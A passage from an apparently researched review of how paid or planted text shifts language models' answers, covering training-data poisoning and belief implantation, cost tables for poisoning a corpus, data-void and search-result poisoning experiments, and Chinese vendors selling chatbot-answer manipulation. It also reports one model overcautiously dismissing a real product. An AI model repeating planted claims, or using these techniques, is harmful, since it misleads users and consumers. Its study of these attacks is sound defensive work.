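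Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.001% poison, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much poison, the shift after tuning was 2.6 points. Changes this small, measured on 20 test exchanges per pair, may be partly noise.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures in the table come from exchanges with labels for the user and the assistant, which are easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested a version without the labels, which looks more like an ordinary web page. At the highest poison rate, this version moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, but the shift was −0.3 after instruction tuning. A press release is even less like a question-and-answer exchange, so its effect might be even less likely to survive tuning.

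These results are less alarming than Zhang and colleagues' earlier ones, but the two experiments used different tuning data and comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also found lasting preferences in larger models, with no clear relation to size, so the decline Graf and colleagues saw may not continue above 1.3 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared statements and did not measure what the models would write. An 11-point shift therefore does not mean a model would recommend the brand in 11% more of its answers.

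The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment at the same rate, in which Alber and colleagues made 0.001% of a model's training data medical misinformation. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

### Depth of belief

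A model may repeat a claim when someone asks about it directly, then drop it under questioning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief depth" for how well a claim withstands such questioning and how much it influences related answers. They studied it with synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true, and researchers then fine-tune another model on them. Their standard training set had 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They mainly fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

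Slocum and colleagues tested models in several ways besides asking whether the claim was true. One model had been trained on documents stating that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Finally, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether a model represented the false claim the same way as true statements.

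Researchers implanted 24 false claims in language models, and the models generally adopted the plausible ones. These included claims about recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Models used the claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the opponent. In tests on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

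Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. The probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. In a stricter version of the probe test, no probe could separate true statements from the implanted claims about events after the model's training cutoff, or from three of the five claims about earlier events.

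Most claims in paid text are closer to the plausible group than to the inverse cube law, because a claim that a product is reliable or a policy is popular rarely contradicts basic facts.

Implanted claims usually began to show after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Variety among the documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the claim's influence on related tasks. The source's apparent credibility mattered very little. Documents that cited well-known people and institutions worked no better than versions that cited invented ones or none. If pretraining works the same way, a respected outlet's name on a press release adds little to the release's effect on the model's weights.

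Changing a model's answers through pretraining would probably take more text. Slocum and colleagues' documents came at the end of training, made up half of the material, and all supported the same story. Instruction tuning might have weakened the result, but none followed. The experiments also dealt only with isolated facts. Other researchers have tried to shift models' broader outlooks through extra pretraining on Chinese state media or on stories about benevolent AI.

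Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to avoid training a new model for every claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its documents. They wanted the model to accept any new fact in that tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about unfamiliar facts, the fine-tuned model did this without mentioning the tag 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

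Under pressure, however, this model abandoned claims more easily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A claim in a prompt therefore seems to produce a weaker belief than training on documents about it, even in a model specially trained to accept such claims.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim. They were much weaker when a document-trained model processed the claim it had learned, although it still registered other false claims as false. The training also left the models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

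### Fixed share or fixed count

The cost of influencing a model depends heavily on whether it takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A share of 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or 250,000 press releases of 600 tokens each. That is more than three quarters of what PR Newswire distributes in a year for all its clients. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, as much text as 700 such releases.

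The costs below are based on EIN Presswire's bulk price of about $50 per release and on the assumption that each release enters the corpus once. If only one in ten releases passed filtering, each cost would be ten times as high.

| Assumption | Tokens | Releases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 0.1%, as in Zhang and colleagues' preference test | 15 billion | 25 million | $1.25 billion |
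| Fixed share of 0.001%, the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried | 150 million | 250,000 | $12.5 million |
| Fixed count, as in Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning | 1–5 million | 1,700–8,300 | $83,000–$417,000 |
| Fixed count, as in Souly and colleagues' backdoor | 420,000 | 700 | $35,000 |

None of these amounts is a known threshold for changing a belief in a model of Llama 3's scale. Graf and colleagues chose 0.001% as a test condition, and their base models' answers changed even at that rate. The largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of Llama 3's total.

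A fixed number of texts is the best guide for triggers, because no other text in the corpus competes with them. It is probably also a fair guide for claims about a new product or an obscure person, where a few hundred differently worded texts could be most of the corpus's text on that subject. Instruction tuning could still weaken the effect, as it did with the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' work.

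For a disputed claim on a well-covered subject, the share matters more, but probably the share of text on that subject and not of the whole corpus. Rearranging the frequency rule gives the number of texts needed to reach a probability p against m opposing texts:

n = m × p / (1 − p)

If a model gave a claim with a probability equal to the claim's share of the texts on its subject, a claim opposed by 10,000 texts would need about 3,300 supporting texts to reach 25% and 10,000 to reach 50%. In a local dispute that only 40 other texts describe, 40 would be enough to reach 50%. Real models depart from this rule, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the same budget could change a model's answers a great deal on a neglected subject and hardly at all on a famous one.

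## How does a newly published page get into a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot with web search can repeat a claim that first appeared online yesterday. Nobody has to retrain the model, but the system has to find the page and the model then has to make use of it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, express this as

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

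Whether a new page gets into a chatbot's answer depends on two factors. The first is exposure, which means that a search returned the page's text to the system. The second is the chance that the answer then mentions whatever the text promotes.

Researchers measured how often deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, retrieved a promotional text and how often they then repeated it. Whenever a search returned a particular page, such as a popular Reddit thread, the researchers' software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the copy the agent saw, leaving the live page unchanged. An agent called Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. It never did so when its searches missed the page.

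### From the question to the search results

A new page can't affect an answer that comes entirely from a model's training, and chatbots answer some questions without searching the web, or at least without citing a source. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services. Grok and Perplexity cited web pages every time, but Google's AI search did so for only 81% of the questions.

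When a system does search, it first rewrites the question as search queries, which publishers do not see. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers, possibly including Microsoft's Bing for business and university accounts, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The system will probably keep an unusual name from the question in its queries, though not always. No service ever cited the articles that Liu and colleagues published about an invented aroma storage box, apparently because the systems misread the box's name and searched for something else.

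The system then needs the text of the pages, which it can download on the spot or take from copies stored in a search index. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, worked out which chatbots use which method. They built 20 websites that showed each crawler different details, such as a different home town for the same person, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The details in an answer revealed which crawler had collected them. Chatbots often repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had seen, so in many cases a page has to be in a search index before a chatbot can use it.

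Stored copies of a page can also remain available after the page is taken down. Seiden and colleagues found that taking a website offline did little to stop chatbots from repeating its content if a search engine had already indexed it. After Liu and colleagues deleted their test articles, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao kept citing some of them throughout the four days of monitoring that followed.

The model may receive very little of a page's text. Search engines return a snippet of about 25 words with each result, and the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested normally received only the snippet for Reddit threads, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. Thirteen planted words then made up about a third of the text the model received from that page.

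Finally, the model writes its answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, call a page "cited" if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, "used" if the answer contains only the content, and "listed" if the answer contains only the link.

### The choice of site

Liu and colleagues collected answers containing 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Across the services, the share of citations going to the 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin.

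Reddit was the most cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT, where it supplied just 3.2% of citations. Some Chinese services heavily cited sites owned by their parent companies. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of the citations on its Wenxin service, nearly 14 times their share on the other services.

On average, about eight of the ten sites each service cited most let ordinary users publish. Liu and colleagues tried to post on 22 publishing sites and rated 15 as having low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to publishing. Yahoo was one of the difficult sites because it accepts articles only from media partners. A press-release package that includes Yahoo gets round that barrier, which may be part of what the buyer is paying for.

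These figures describe whole sites. They do not show that members of the public wrote the cited pages, or that the pages were wrong.

To test whether the site itself matters, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The two articles made conflicting claims, so the researchers could tell which one an answer had drawn on. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The researchers then kept adding posts to the less-cited sites. The most successful of those sites needed 20 posts before any service cited one. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts went uncited for a week.

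Publishing more articles on a single popular site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu, a Chinese portal, produced 24 citations across the ten services, and 20 articles produced 128. However, the test used a different invented product for each number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the products.

A new content farm is more like the self-hosted WordPress site than like Sohu. A press release has an advantage because its copies appear on sites that search engines already index. Liu and colleagues did not test press-release wires, so the size of that advantage is still unknown.

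### Data voids and invented subjects

Publishing on a good site matters less in a data void, where so little has been written about a subject that the publisher's page may be the only relevant one the search engine has. An invented subject is the extreme case, because every page about it comes from whoever invented it.

Liu and colleagues compared an invented subject with one that people already discuss. They published 27 articles on three topics across nine sites and queried all ten services for a week. The topics were the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a made-up engineering method; whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years; and an invented keyboard. Each article contained false details they could look for in the answers, such as a 94.7% reduction in fuel-tank cavitation. The percentages below count responses only from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

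| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses citing an article | Responses with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The invented keyboard did much worse than the invented engineering method. The questions about the keyboard were requests for buying advice and comparisons, which also covered familiar products, so real keyboards could compete for a place in the answer even though the keyboard's name was invented.

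They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a soymilk shop, a toy and a television programme. This time they published one post on each of three sites that had done well before. Over a week, 32.4% of 2,100 responses cited a planted page and 28.8% contained a planted detail. Every subject except an aroma storage box appeared in at least one answer. DeepSeek cited none of the posts.

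Such rates apply to people who ask about the invention, and hardly anyone will ask without having heard of it somewhere. Guerra and colleagues call this earlier exposure priming. In their example, someone in a parents' forum praises an invented supplement called Ulvexa and urges others to look it up. A parent who then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children believes they are checking independently, but the search leads to pages by the same promoter.

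The researchers devised 56 data voids, published a single page of 700 to 1,000 words for each, and waited 25 days. They then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and got 504 responses. Of these, 31% cited, used or listed the planted page.

The 56 pages were on three kinds of site. The table gives the share of responses in which the page appeared, which differed greatly by kind of site.

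| Site | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over six years old, indexed automatically by Google | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New, pages submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the pages that nobody had submitted raises the overall rate to 42.3%. Those pages probably failed because the search engines had not found them, so even a perfect data void does not help a publisher whose page is not indexed. The older site also differed from the new ones in its existing content and its links from other sites, and the experiment does not show which of these differences helped.

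New sites did better in Guerra and colleagues' study than the WordPress site did in Liu and colleagues'. Guerra and colleagues waited more than three weeks, while Liu and colleagues waited one, and submitted some of their pages to Google. The subjects of their pages also had almost no other coverage, whereas Liu and colleagues' travel destinations were real places.

Guerra and colleagues used five types of void, which the researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had identified in ordinary web search. False claims attached to a recent event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, were the most likely to appear, with odds about 3.6 times the average. This may be because search engines favour recent pages. Conspiracy theories, such as the claim that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas, were the least likely, with odds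 about 0.3 times the average. The systems may respond more cautiously to loaded questions of this kind, though the experiment did not test the reason. Made-up terms, outdated terms and new names for familiar ideas fell in between.

### The wording of the page and the question

Guerra and colleagues tested 15 page features that agencies selling generative engine optimisation commonly recommend or discourage. They used a set of difficult research questions for which the relevant pages were known, and checked ChatGPT's logs to see which pages it had retrieved. Pages that used technical terms correctly or gave statistics had more than twice the odds of retrieval. A summary near the top did not affect retrieval but raised the odds of citation by about a third. Stuffing a page with keywords cut the odds of retrieval by more than 60%.

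These are correlations. Pages in fluent prose had lower odds of both retrieval and citation, but good writing is unlikely to be the cause. The features may partly reflect the type of page, since a table-filled reference page contains many statistics and little continuous prose.

In the data-void experiment, the researchers gave 46 pages all five of the most promising features and removed them from the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds. A likely explanation is that these features help a page beat competing pages, which don't exist in a data void.

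The wording of the user's question had a somewhat larger effect. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of responses instead of 31%. This could benefit a campaign that teaches its audience what to search for.

The user's tone mattered little. The page appeared in 34% of responses when the user sounded excited, 31% when neutral and 28% when sceptical, and differences this small could be due to chance.

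### Citation and endorsement

Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the publisher even if it cited the page to warn against it, so their 31% is not the rate at which chatbots accepted the claims. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, only 26.8% included a warning or expressed some doubt. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. A sceptical user is therefore about as likely as anyone else to be shown the page, but more likely to be told that no other source supports its claim.

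A chatbot may also cite a page without any visible effect on its answer. After Perplexity first cited an article on the Cactus Gravity Protocol, it did so in 13 of 35 responses, none of which contained a planted detail.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models would recommend a brand planted in their search results. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that called for a recommended product or service. Thirteen models answered them using a simulated search engine that returned real Google results. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with some results replaced by planted ones, using different kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 runs per model. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the planted brand.

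The choice of model mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted brand, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of the manipulated runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%. Lighter versions of a model generally recommended the brand more often than larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, did so in 12.5% of runs.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
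|---|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the model orders | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text posing as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Technical tricks had little effect on the models, which were much more vulnerable to pages that looked like ordinary evidence, especially several pages that supported each other. In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, the endorsement rate rose from 39% with one such page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source did not raise the rate, and its position among the ten results made no significant difference.

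The copies of a syndicated press release share the same text, like the repeated source, but appear under the names of different outlets, like the independent ones. Chen and colleagues did not test this combination, so it is hard to say which of these results applies. The copies should carry little extra weight if a model treats them as one announcement, but they could pass for a consensus if it counts each outlet separately.

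Planted pages could also influence answers that did not recommend the brand. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the planted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the chain of authority, review and forum post, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the brand still moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean version.

A model that resists manipulation on one subject may not resist it on another. In tests asking which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, three planted pages led GPT-5.4-mini to recommend a nonexistent add-on in all ten cases. The model searches little, and the researchers think it relies mainly on its training data, which would protect it on familiar consumer questions but not on recent software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the false add-ons. However, in eight of ten tests where the search results contained no planted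 pages, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw itself or its real add-ons, so its caution also hurt legitimate new products.

Deep-research agents seem easier to mislead. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, each running on three models. For every task they prepared documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the material the agent could search. They counted only reports that presented the false conclusion as a finding. No reports did so without a planted document, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding up to four more made little difference.

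The agents' adoption of the false conclusion varied with the style and supposed origin of the documents. With three documents per task, they adopted it in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers, 44.0% when they looked like news articles and 37.5% when they looked like social-media posts. The rate was 46.2% for papers attributed to little-known institutions, lower than for those attributed to prestigious ones. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent credibility hardly mattered in fine-tuning. A respected outlet's name may therefore increase a press release's influence more when a model retrieves it than when a model is trained on it.

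An inability to recognise false documents does not fully explain the agents' failure, because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when asked to check them. Instructing one agent to verify evidence reduced its adoption rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

In both endorsement experiments, the researchers put the planted pages into the search material themselves, so the results estimate how often a model endorses a page once a search has returned it, which is the second factor in the formula at the start of this section. If a page turned up in 5% of searches on its subject and the model endorsed it half of those times, the model would endorse it in only 2.5% of answers on that subject.

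### Well-covered disputes

The main obstacle for a new page on a well-covered subject is getting into the search results. Zhang and colleagues found almost no Reddit threads or similar pages that appeared repeatedly for questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and other established sources filled the results. Their method therefore had almost no pages to alter on that topic, but it did well on topics such as cancelling a cable subscription, where people rely on forums. Because they altered pages that already ranked well, a buyer of paid text, who starts with a new page, has a harder task.

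Of the topics Liu and colleagues tested, the question about junior programmers is the closest to a public dispute. The 18.8% in the table covers only three services in the days after each first cited an article. Across all ten services and the whole week, about 5% of responses on the topic cited one of the articles and about 1% repeated a planted detail. The researchers did not measure whether the articles changed the position taken in any answer. They also avoided politics and health for ethical reasons, so their results do not cover the disputes in which manipulation would do the most harm.

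Guerra and colleagues did not compare data voids with well-covered subjects either. However, they attached one false claim, about the acrylic-nail trade, to the heavily reported Epstein case, and it appeared in one of nine responses.

A model may still weigh the evidence badly once a misleading page reaches it. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary research questions with plenty of real sources, and a single misleading document was often enough to produce a false conclusion. But many of these conclusions concerned a study, method or event that did not exist, so real sources on the subject would have had no reason to mention or refute it.

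A famous dispute can therefore contain small data voids, or questions that few pages address. Suppose a trade association issues a press release about its own report, with a new statistic and a catchy name for the problem. A chatbot asked about the dispute in general will draw on years of journalism and research, in which the release is one source among many. If someone asks about the report by name, the chatbot may rely almost entirely on the release and its copies. Some researchers similarly attribute chatbots' citations of pro-Kremlin sites to a lack of other pages on the questions asked.

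## What do buyers of press releases and AI-visibility services get?

Many buyers of press releases now hope that chatbots will cite their releases. In a PR Newswire survey of 1,016 communications professionals in 30 countries, described in Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026), 34% counted visibility in AI answers among their measures of a release's success, while 76% counted media coverage. The wires encourage this hope. PR Newswire's president called releases "heavily cited by large language models" in *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases*, the company's announcement about the previous year's survey. Sellers of generative engine optimisation (GEO) go further and promise clients a place in the answer itself. Both claims are most accurate for subjects that few other pages cover.

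### How often chatbots cite press releases

Muck Rack, which sells software that PR staff use to find and pitch journalists, has published three editions of a study of the pages that chatbots cite. The second edition, *What is AI Reading?* (2025), covers more than a million links that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity supplied between July and December 2025. Press releases rose from 1.2% of all links to about 6% over those months. Their share was back down to 1.1% in the third edition (May 2026), according to PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today*.

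BuzzStream found much lower shares in *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*. The company used 3,600 questions to collect 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products (Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode) in the week beginning 27 January 2026.

| What the firm counted | Period | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Muck Rack: press releases on any site | July 2025 | 1.2% |
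| Muck Rack: press releases on any site | December 2025 | about 6% |
| PR Daily, from Muck Rack: press releases | May 2026 | 1.1% |
| Muck Rack: the sites of three wires | July 2025 | 0.2% |
| Muck Rack: the sites of three wires | December 2025 | 1% |
| BuzzStream: wire sites | January 2026 | 0.21% |
| BuzzStream: releases on syndication sites such as Yahoo and MSN | January 2026 | 0.04% |
| BuzzStream: companies' own newsrooms | January 2026 | 2.98% |

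Muck Rack's own summary of the December edition gives the rise as 0.2% to 1% for press releases in general, but those figures cover only links to PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire.

The two firms' figures differ partly because Muck Rack has one category for releases on any site, while BuzzStream splits them by where they appeared. BuzzStream's three shares add up to 3.2%, which is between Muck Rack's December and May figures. However, some newsroom pages are not press releases, and a company can publish in its own newsroom without paying a wire. BuzzStream acknowledges that some sites repost releases without labelling them. It probably counted some of those copies as ordinary news, so the true share of syndicated releases may be above 0.04%.

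Muck Rack put the wires' own sites at 1% in December, while BuzzStream put them at 0.21% a month later. Differences in the questions asked may explain part of this gap, which classification cannot explain. BuzzStream asked only about major brands, with questions such as "What is Chase known for?" that many other pages can answer. Muck Rack's sample questions also cover smaller firms and topics such as the size of the frozen-fruit market. In its May 2026 edition, press releases appeared 3.5 times as often in answers about industry trends as in "best of" lists, according to TechIntelPro's *Muck Rack May 2026 Study* (2026). BuzzStream saw a similar pattern, with wire sites reaching 0.37% on informational questions.

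The chatbots also changed. *What is AI actually reading* (McCormick, 2026) quotes Muck Rack's explanation that the fall by May was "mostly due to ChatGPT citing press releases less often". Perplexity may also have contributed, because Muck Rack included it in December but not in July or May. A change in ChatGPT would have barely affected BuzzStream's totals. Newsroom pages made up 18.15% of ChatGPT's citations but only 2.98% of citations from all four products, so ChatGPT supplied at most about a sixth of the total.

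Neither firm tested Microsoft Copilot, which may cite releases more readily. In *AI Search Engines Love Press Releases*, OtterlyAI counted citations of two releases it issued in September 2025. Copilot cited 29 pages that carried them, ChatGPT nine, and Google AI Overviews, Perplexity and Gemini between four and eight each. Copies on Business Insider's markets pages and Yahoo Finance received 37 of the 55 citations, and GlobeNewswire's own site received nine. That would support paying extra for placement on a well-known site, but BuzzStream found that AI services cited wire sites about five times as often as syndicated copies. OtterlyAI's result comes from two releases about one company, so it can't show which kind of site is cited more in general.

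All these firms have something to gain from their findings. Muck Rack's customers seek coverage from journalists, and in *Proving PR's Power* Edelsburg, one of its executives, told an audience, "You Can't Pay to Influence LLMs". Yet Muck Rack (2025) announced the first edition of its study in a GlobeNewswire release that also advertised Generative Pulse, its tool for tracking brands in AI answers. BuzzStream, whose users also pitch to news sites, concluded that a wire release does not seem to bring any exposure in AI. OtterlyAI sells tracking, so it benefits if clients believe there are citations to track. The 6% figure is perhaps the most credible evidence in the wires' favour, because it comes from a company that would rather its customers spent their money on something other than wires.

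### Why a small share can still matter

A share of all citations is a poor guide to any single question. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and every answer cites eight pages. Twenty of the questions are about a small manufacturer's new sensor, and the only pages about the sensor are copies of the manufacturer's press release.

| Illustrative numbers | Answers | Citations | Citations of the release | Share |
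|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the sensor | 20 | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| All other questions | 9,980 | 79,840 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 80,000 | 160 | 0.2% |

The researcher would report that press releases supply 0.2% of citations, close to BuzzStream's figure for wire sites. But anyone who asked about the sensor would get only the manufacturer's account.

A larger share of citations could have less effect on the answers. If press releases supplied 6% of the citations and were spread evenly, about half of the answers would cite one release alongside seven other pages. The chatbot might have given the same answers without the releases.

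A press release can help a company a lot when customers already know a product's name and want details. It will probably help less if the company hopes to appear when people ask for the best product of its kind, since competitors' pages and reviews will also turn up. The press release for *Get Found* may have avoided this problem because few pages rank bestselling books on search-engine optimisation.

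### The $14 purchase

GEO vendors offer to get clients into AI answers through whatever publishing that requires. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 vendors, eight Chinese and five English-language, between January 2025 and March 2026. Among those that gave prices, the cheapest plans ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for the Chinese vendors and from $29 to $2,500 a month for the English-language ones. Up to six of the Chinese vendors advertised posting a client's material across many platforms, while the English-language ones mostly sold monitoring of AI answers and help with content.

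To test what a cheap service delivers, Liu and colleagues made up a research technique called PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography and checked that AI services and search engines returned no information about it. They then told a Chinese vendor they were researchers seeking publicity for a recent publication. The vendor offered a self-service plan for $70, a managed plan for $140 a year and posting on a single platform for $14. They chose the $14 option.

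The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts: five on the portal Sohu, four on the news app Toutiao, two on Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. At 19:44 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts in an answer that contained details the researchers had made up.

The posts came from established accounts that had previously covered unrelated lines of business. Access to such accounts was probably a large part of what the buyer paid for. Toutiao, for instance, requires certification, which is open only to accounts with at least 1,000 followers and a regular readership, so a newcomer could not have published there that afternoon.

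The purchase shows that a payment can change a language model's answer within 90 minutes. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it involved only one vendor, one topic and one confirmed citation. PedoSAT also had no competition from other pages, an advantage few paying clients can expect.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, brought the practice to a much larger audience on 15 March 2026, in its annual consumer-rights programme. China Media Project, a research organisation that follows Chinese media, says that at CCTV's request an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an e-commerce site. It cost 39.9 yuan, or about $5, according to aritang, a blogger who summarised the broadcast.

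The insider made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote articles about it and posted them through existing accounts. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name, and it recommended the wristband and cited one of the new articles. Over three days the insider published 11 articles in all: eight supposed expert reviews, two industry rankings and a user review. Two chatbots then included the Apollo-9 when asked to recommend a smart health wristband.

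The Apollo-9 was recommended alongside real wristbands in answers to the general question, even though the question did not name it. No other pages about the product existed, so the planted articles must have been the source. Liu and colleagues' invented keyboard, by contrast, had little success against real products.

CCTV's broadcast does not establish how reliably the method works. CCTV was making a television programme and had good reason to show its successes, and it is unclear how many chatbots and questions it tried. China Media Project also places the broadcast within a wider campaign in which officials and state media have linked "AI poisoning" to ideological threats. That campaign gave CCTV another reason to choose a dramatic example.

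A day after the broadcast, some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Most chatbots soon began to explain that the wristband did not exist. aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which quickly outnumbered the planted articles, rather than to any improvement in how the chatbots evaluate sources. A second test supports that explanation, because a Bilibili video creator used the same method for a different invented product the day after the programme, and the chatbots recommended it too. Few clients of GEO vendors will have their claims corrected by national television coverage.

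### Prices and promises in China

Chinese vendors sell these services openly, including on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, where three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). Some vendors make very specific promises. Lv's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* reports one such promise, from a survey by the business news service Yicai, and Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a service for publicly listed companies.

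| Offer | Price | Promise | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual contract | 6,600 yuan ($900) | A place in the top three of AI answers | aritang |
| One keyword for three months | 3,600 yuan ($522) | A place in several chatbots' recommendations within seven working days | Lv |
| Shaping answers about a company's earnings, per quarter | about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) | 80% to 90% of investors who ask see the tailored version | Caixin Global |

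The earnings service begins before a company publishes its results, when the company, its PR firm and the vendor meet to agree on a message. The vendor then checks how chatbots answer questions investors are likely to ask, writes articles that support the message, and posts them on platforms the chatbots draw on. Clients use such services to bury unfavourable coverage of themselves and to spread damaging material about competitors.

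Some of the vendors' explanations fit the experimental evidence. One told CCTV's reporters that it aimed to build an "evidence chain" across several sources, so that a chatbot comparing them would find that they agreed. That approach worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted search results. Another vendor, a manager surnamed Wang, said that articles have to keep coming because the chatbots' algorithms change every week. Wang has an interest in selling subscriptions, but chatbots do change the sources they cite.

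There is little evidence from satisfied clients. The Star cites a Chinese media report that a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of the list when users asked several AI assistants for boiler brands. The vendor had posted AI-written articles from thousands of accounts. The company's position before the campaign is unknown, so some of that success might have come without the vendor's help.

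The size of the industry is uncertain. The research firm iiMedia, which Lv quotes, estimates that the global GEO market was worth $11.3 billion in 2025, with China accounting for $5.1 billion. Another firm, Global Info Research, quoted by Caixin Global, expects the market to reach only $7.3 billion by 2031. The two firms must be counting different things. iiMedia also points out that the industry has no common measure of results, so a client cannot compare one vendor's "top three" with another's.

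### Tests of English-language chatbots

The best-known English-language test involved no payment. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, and only Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

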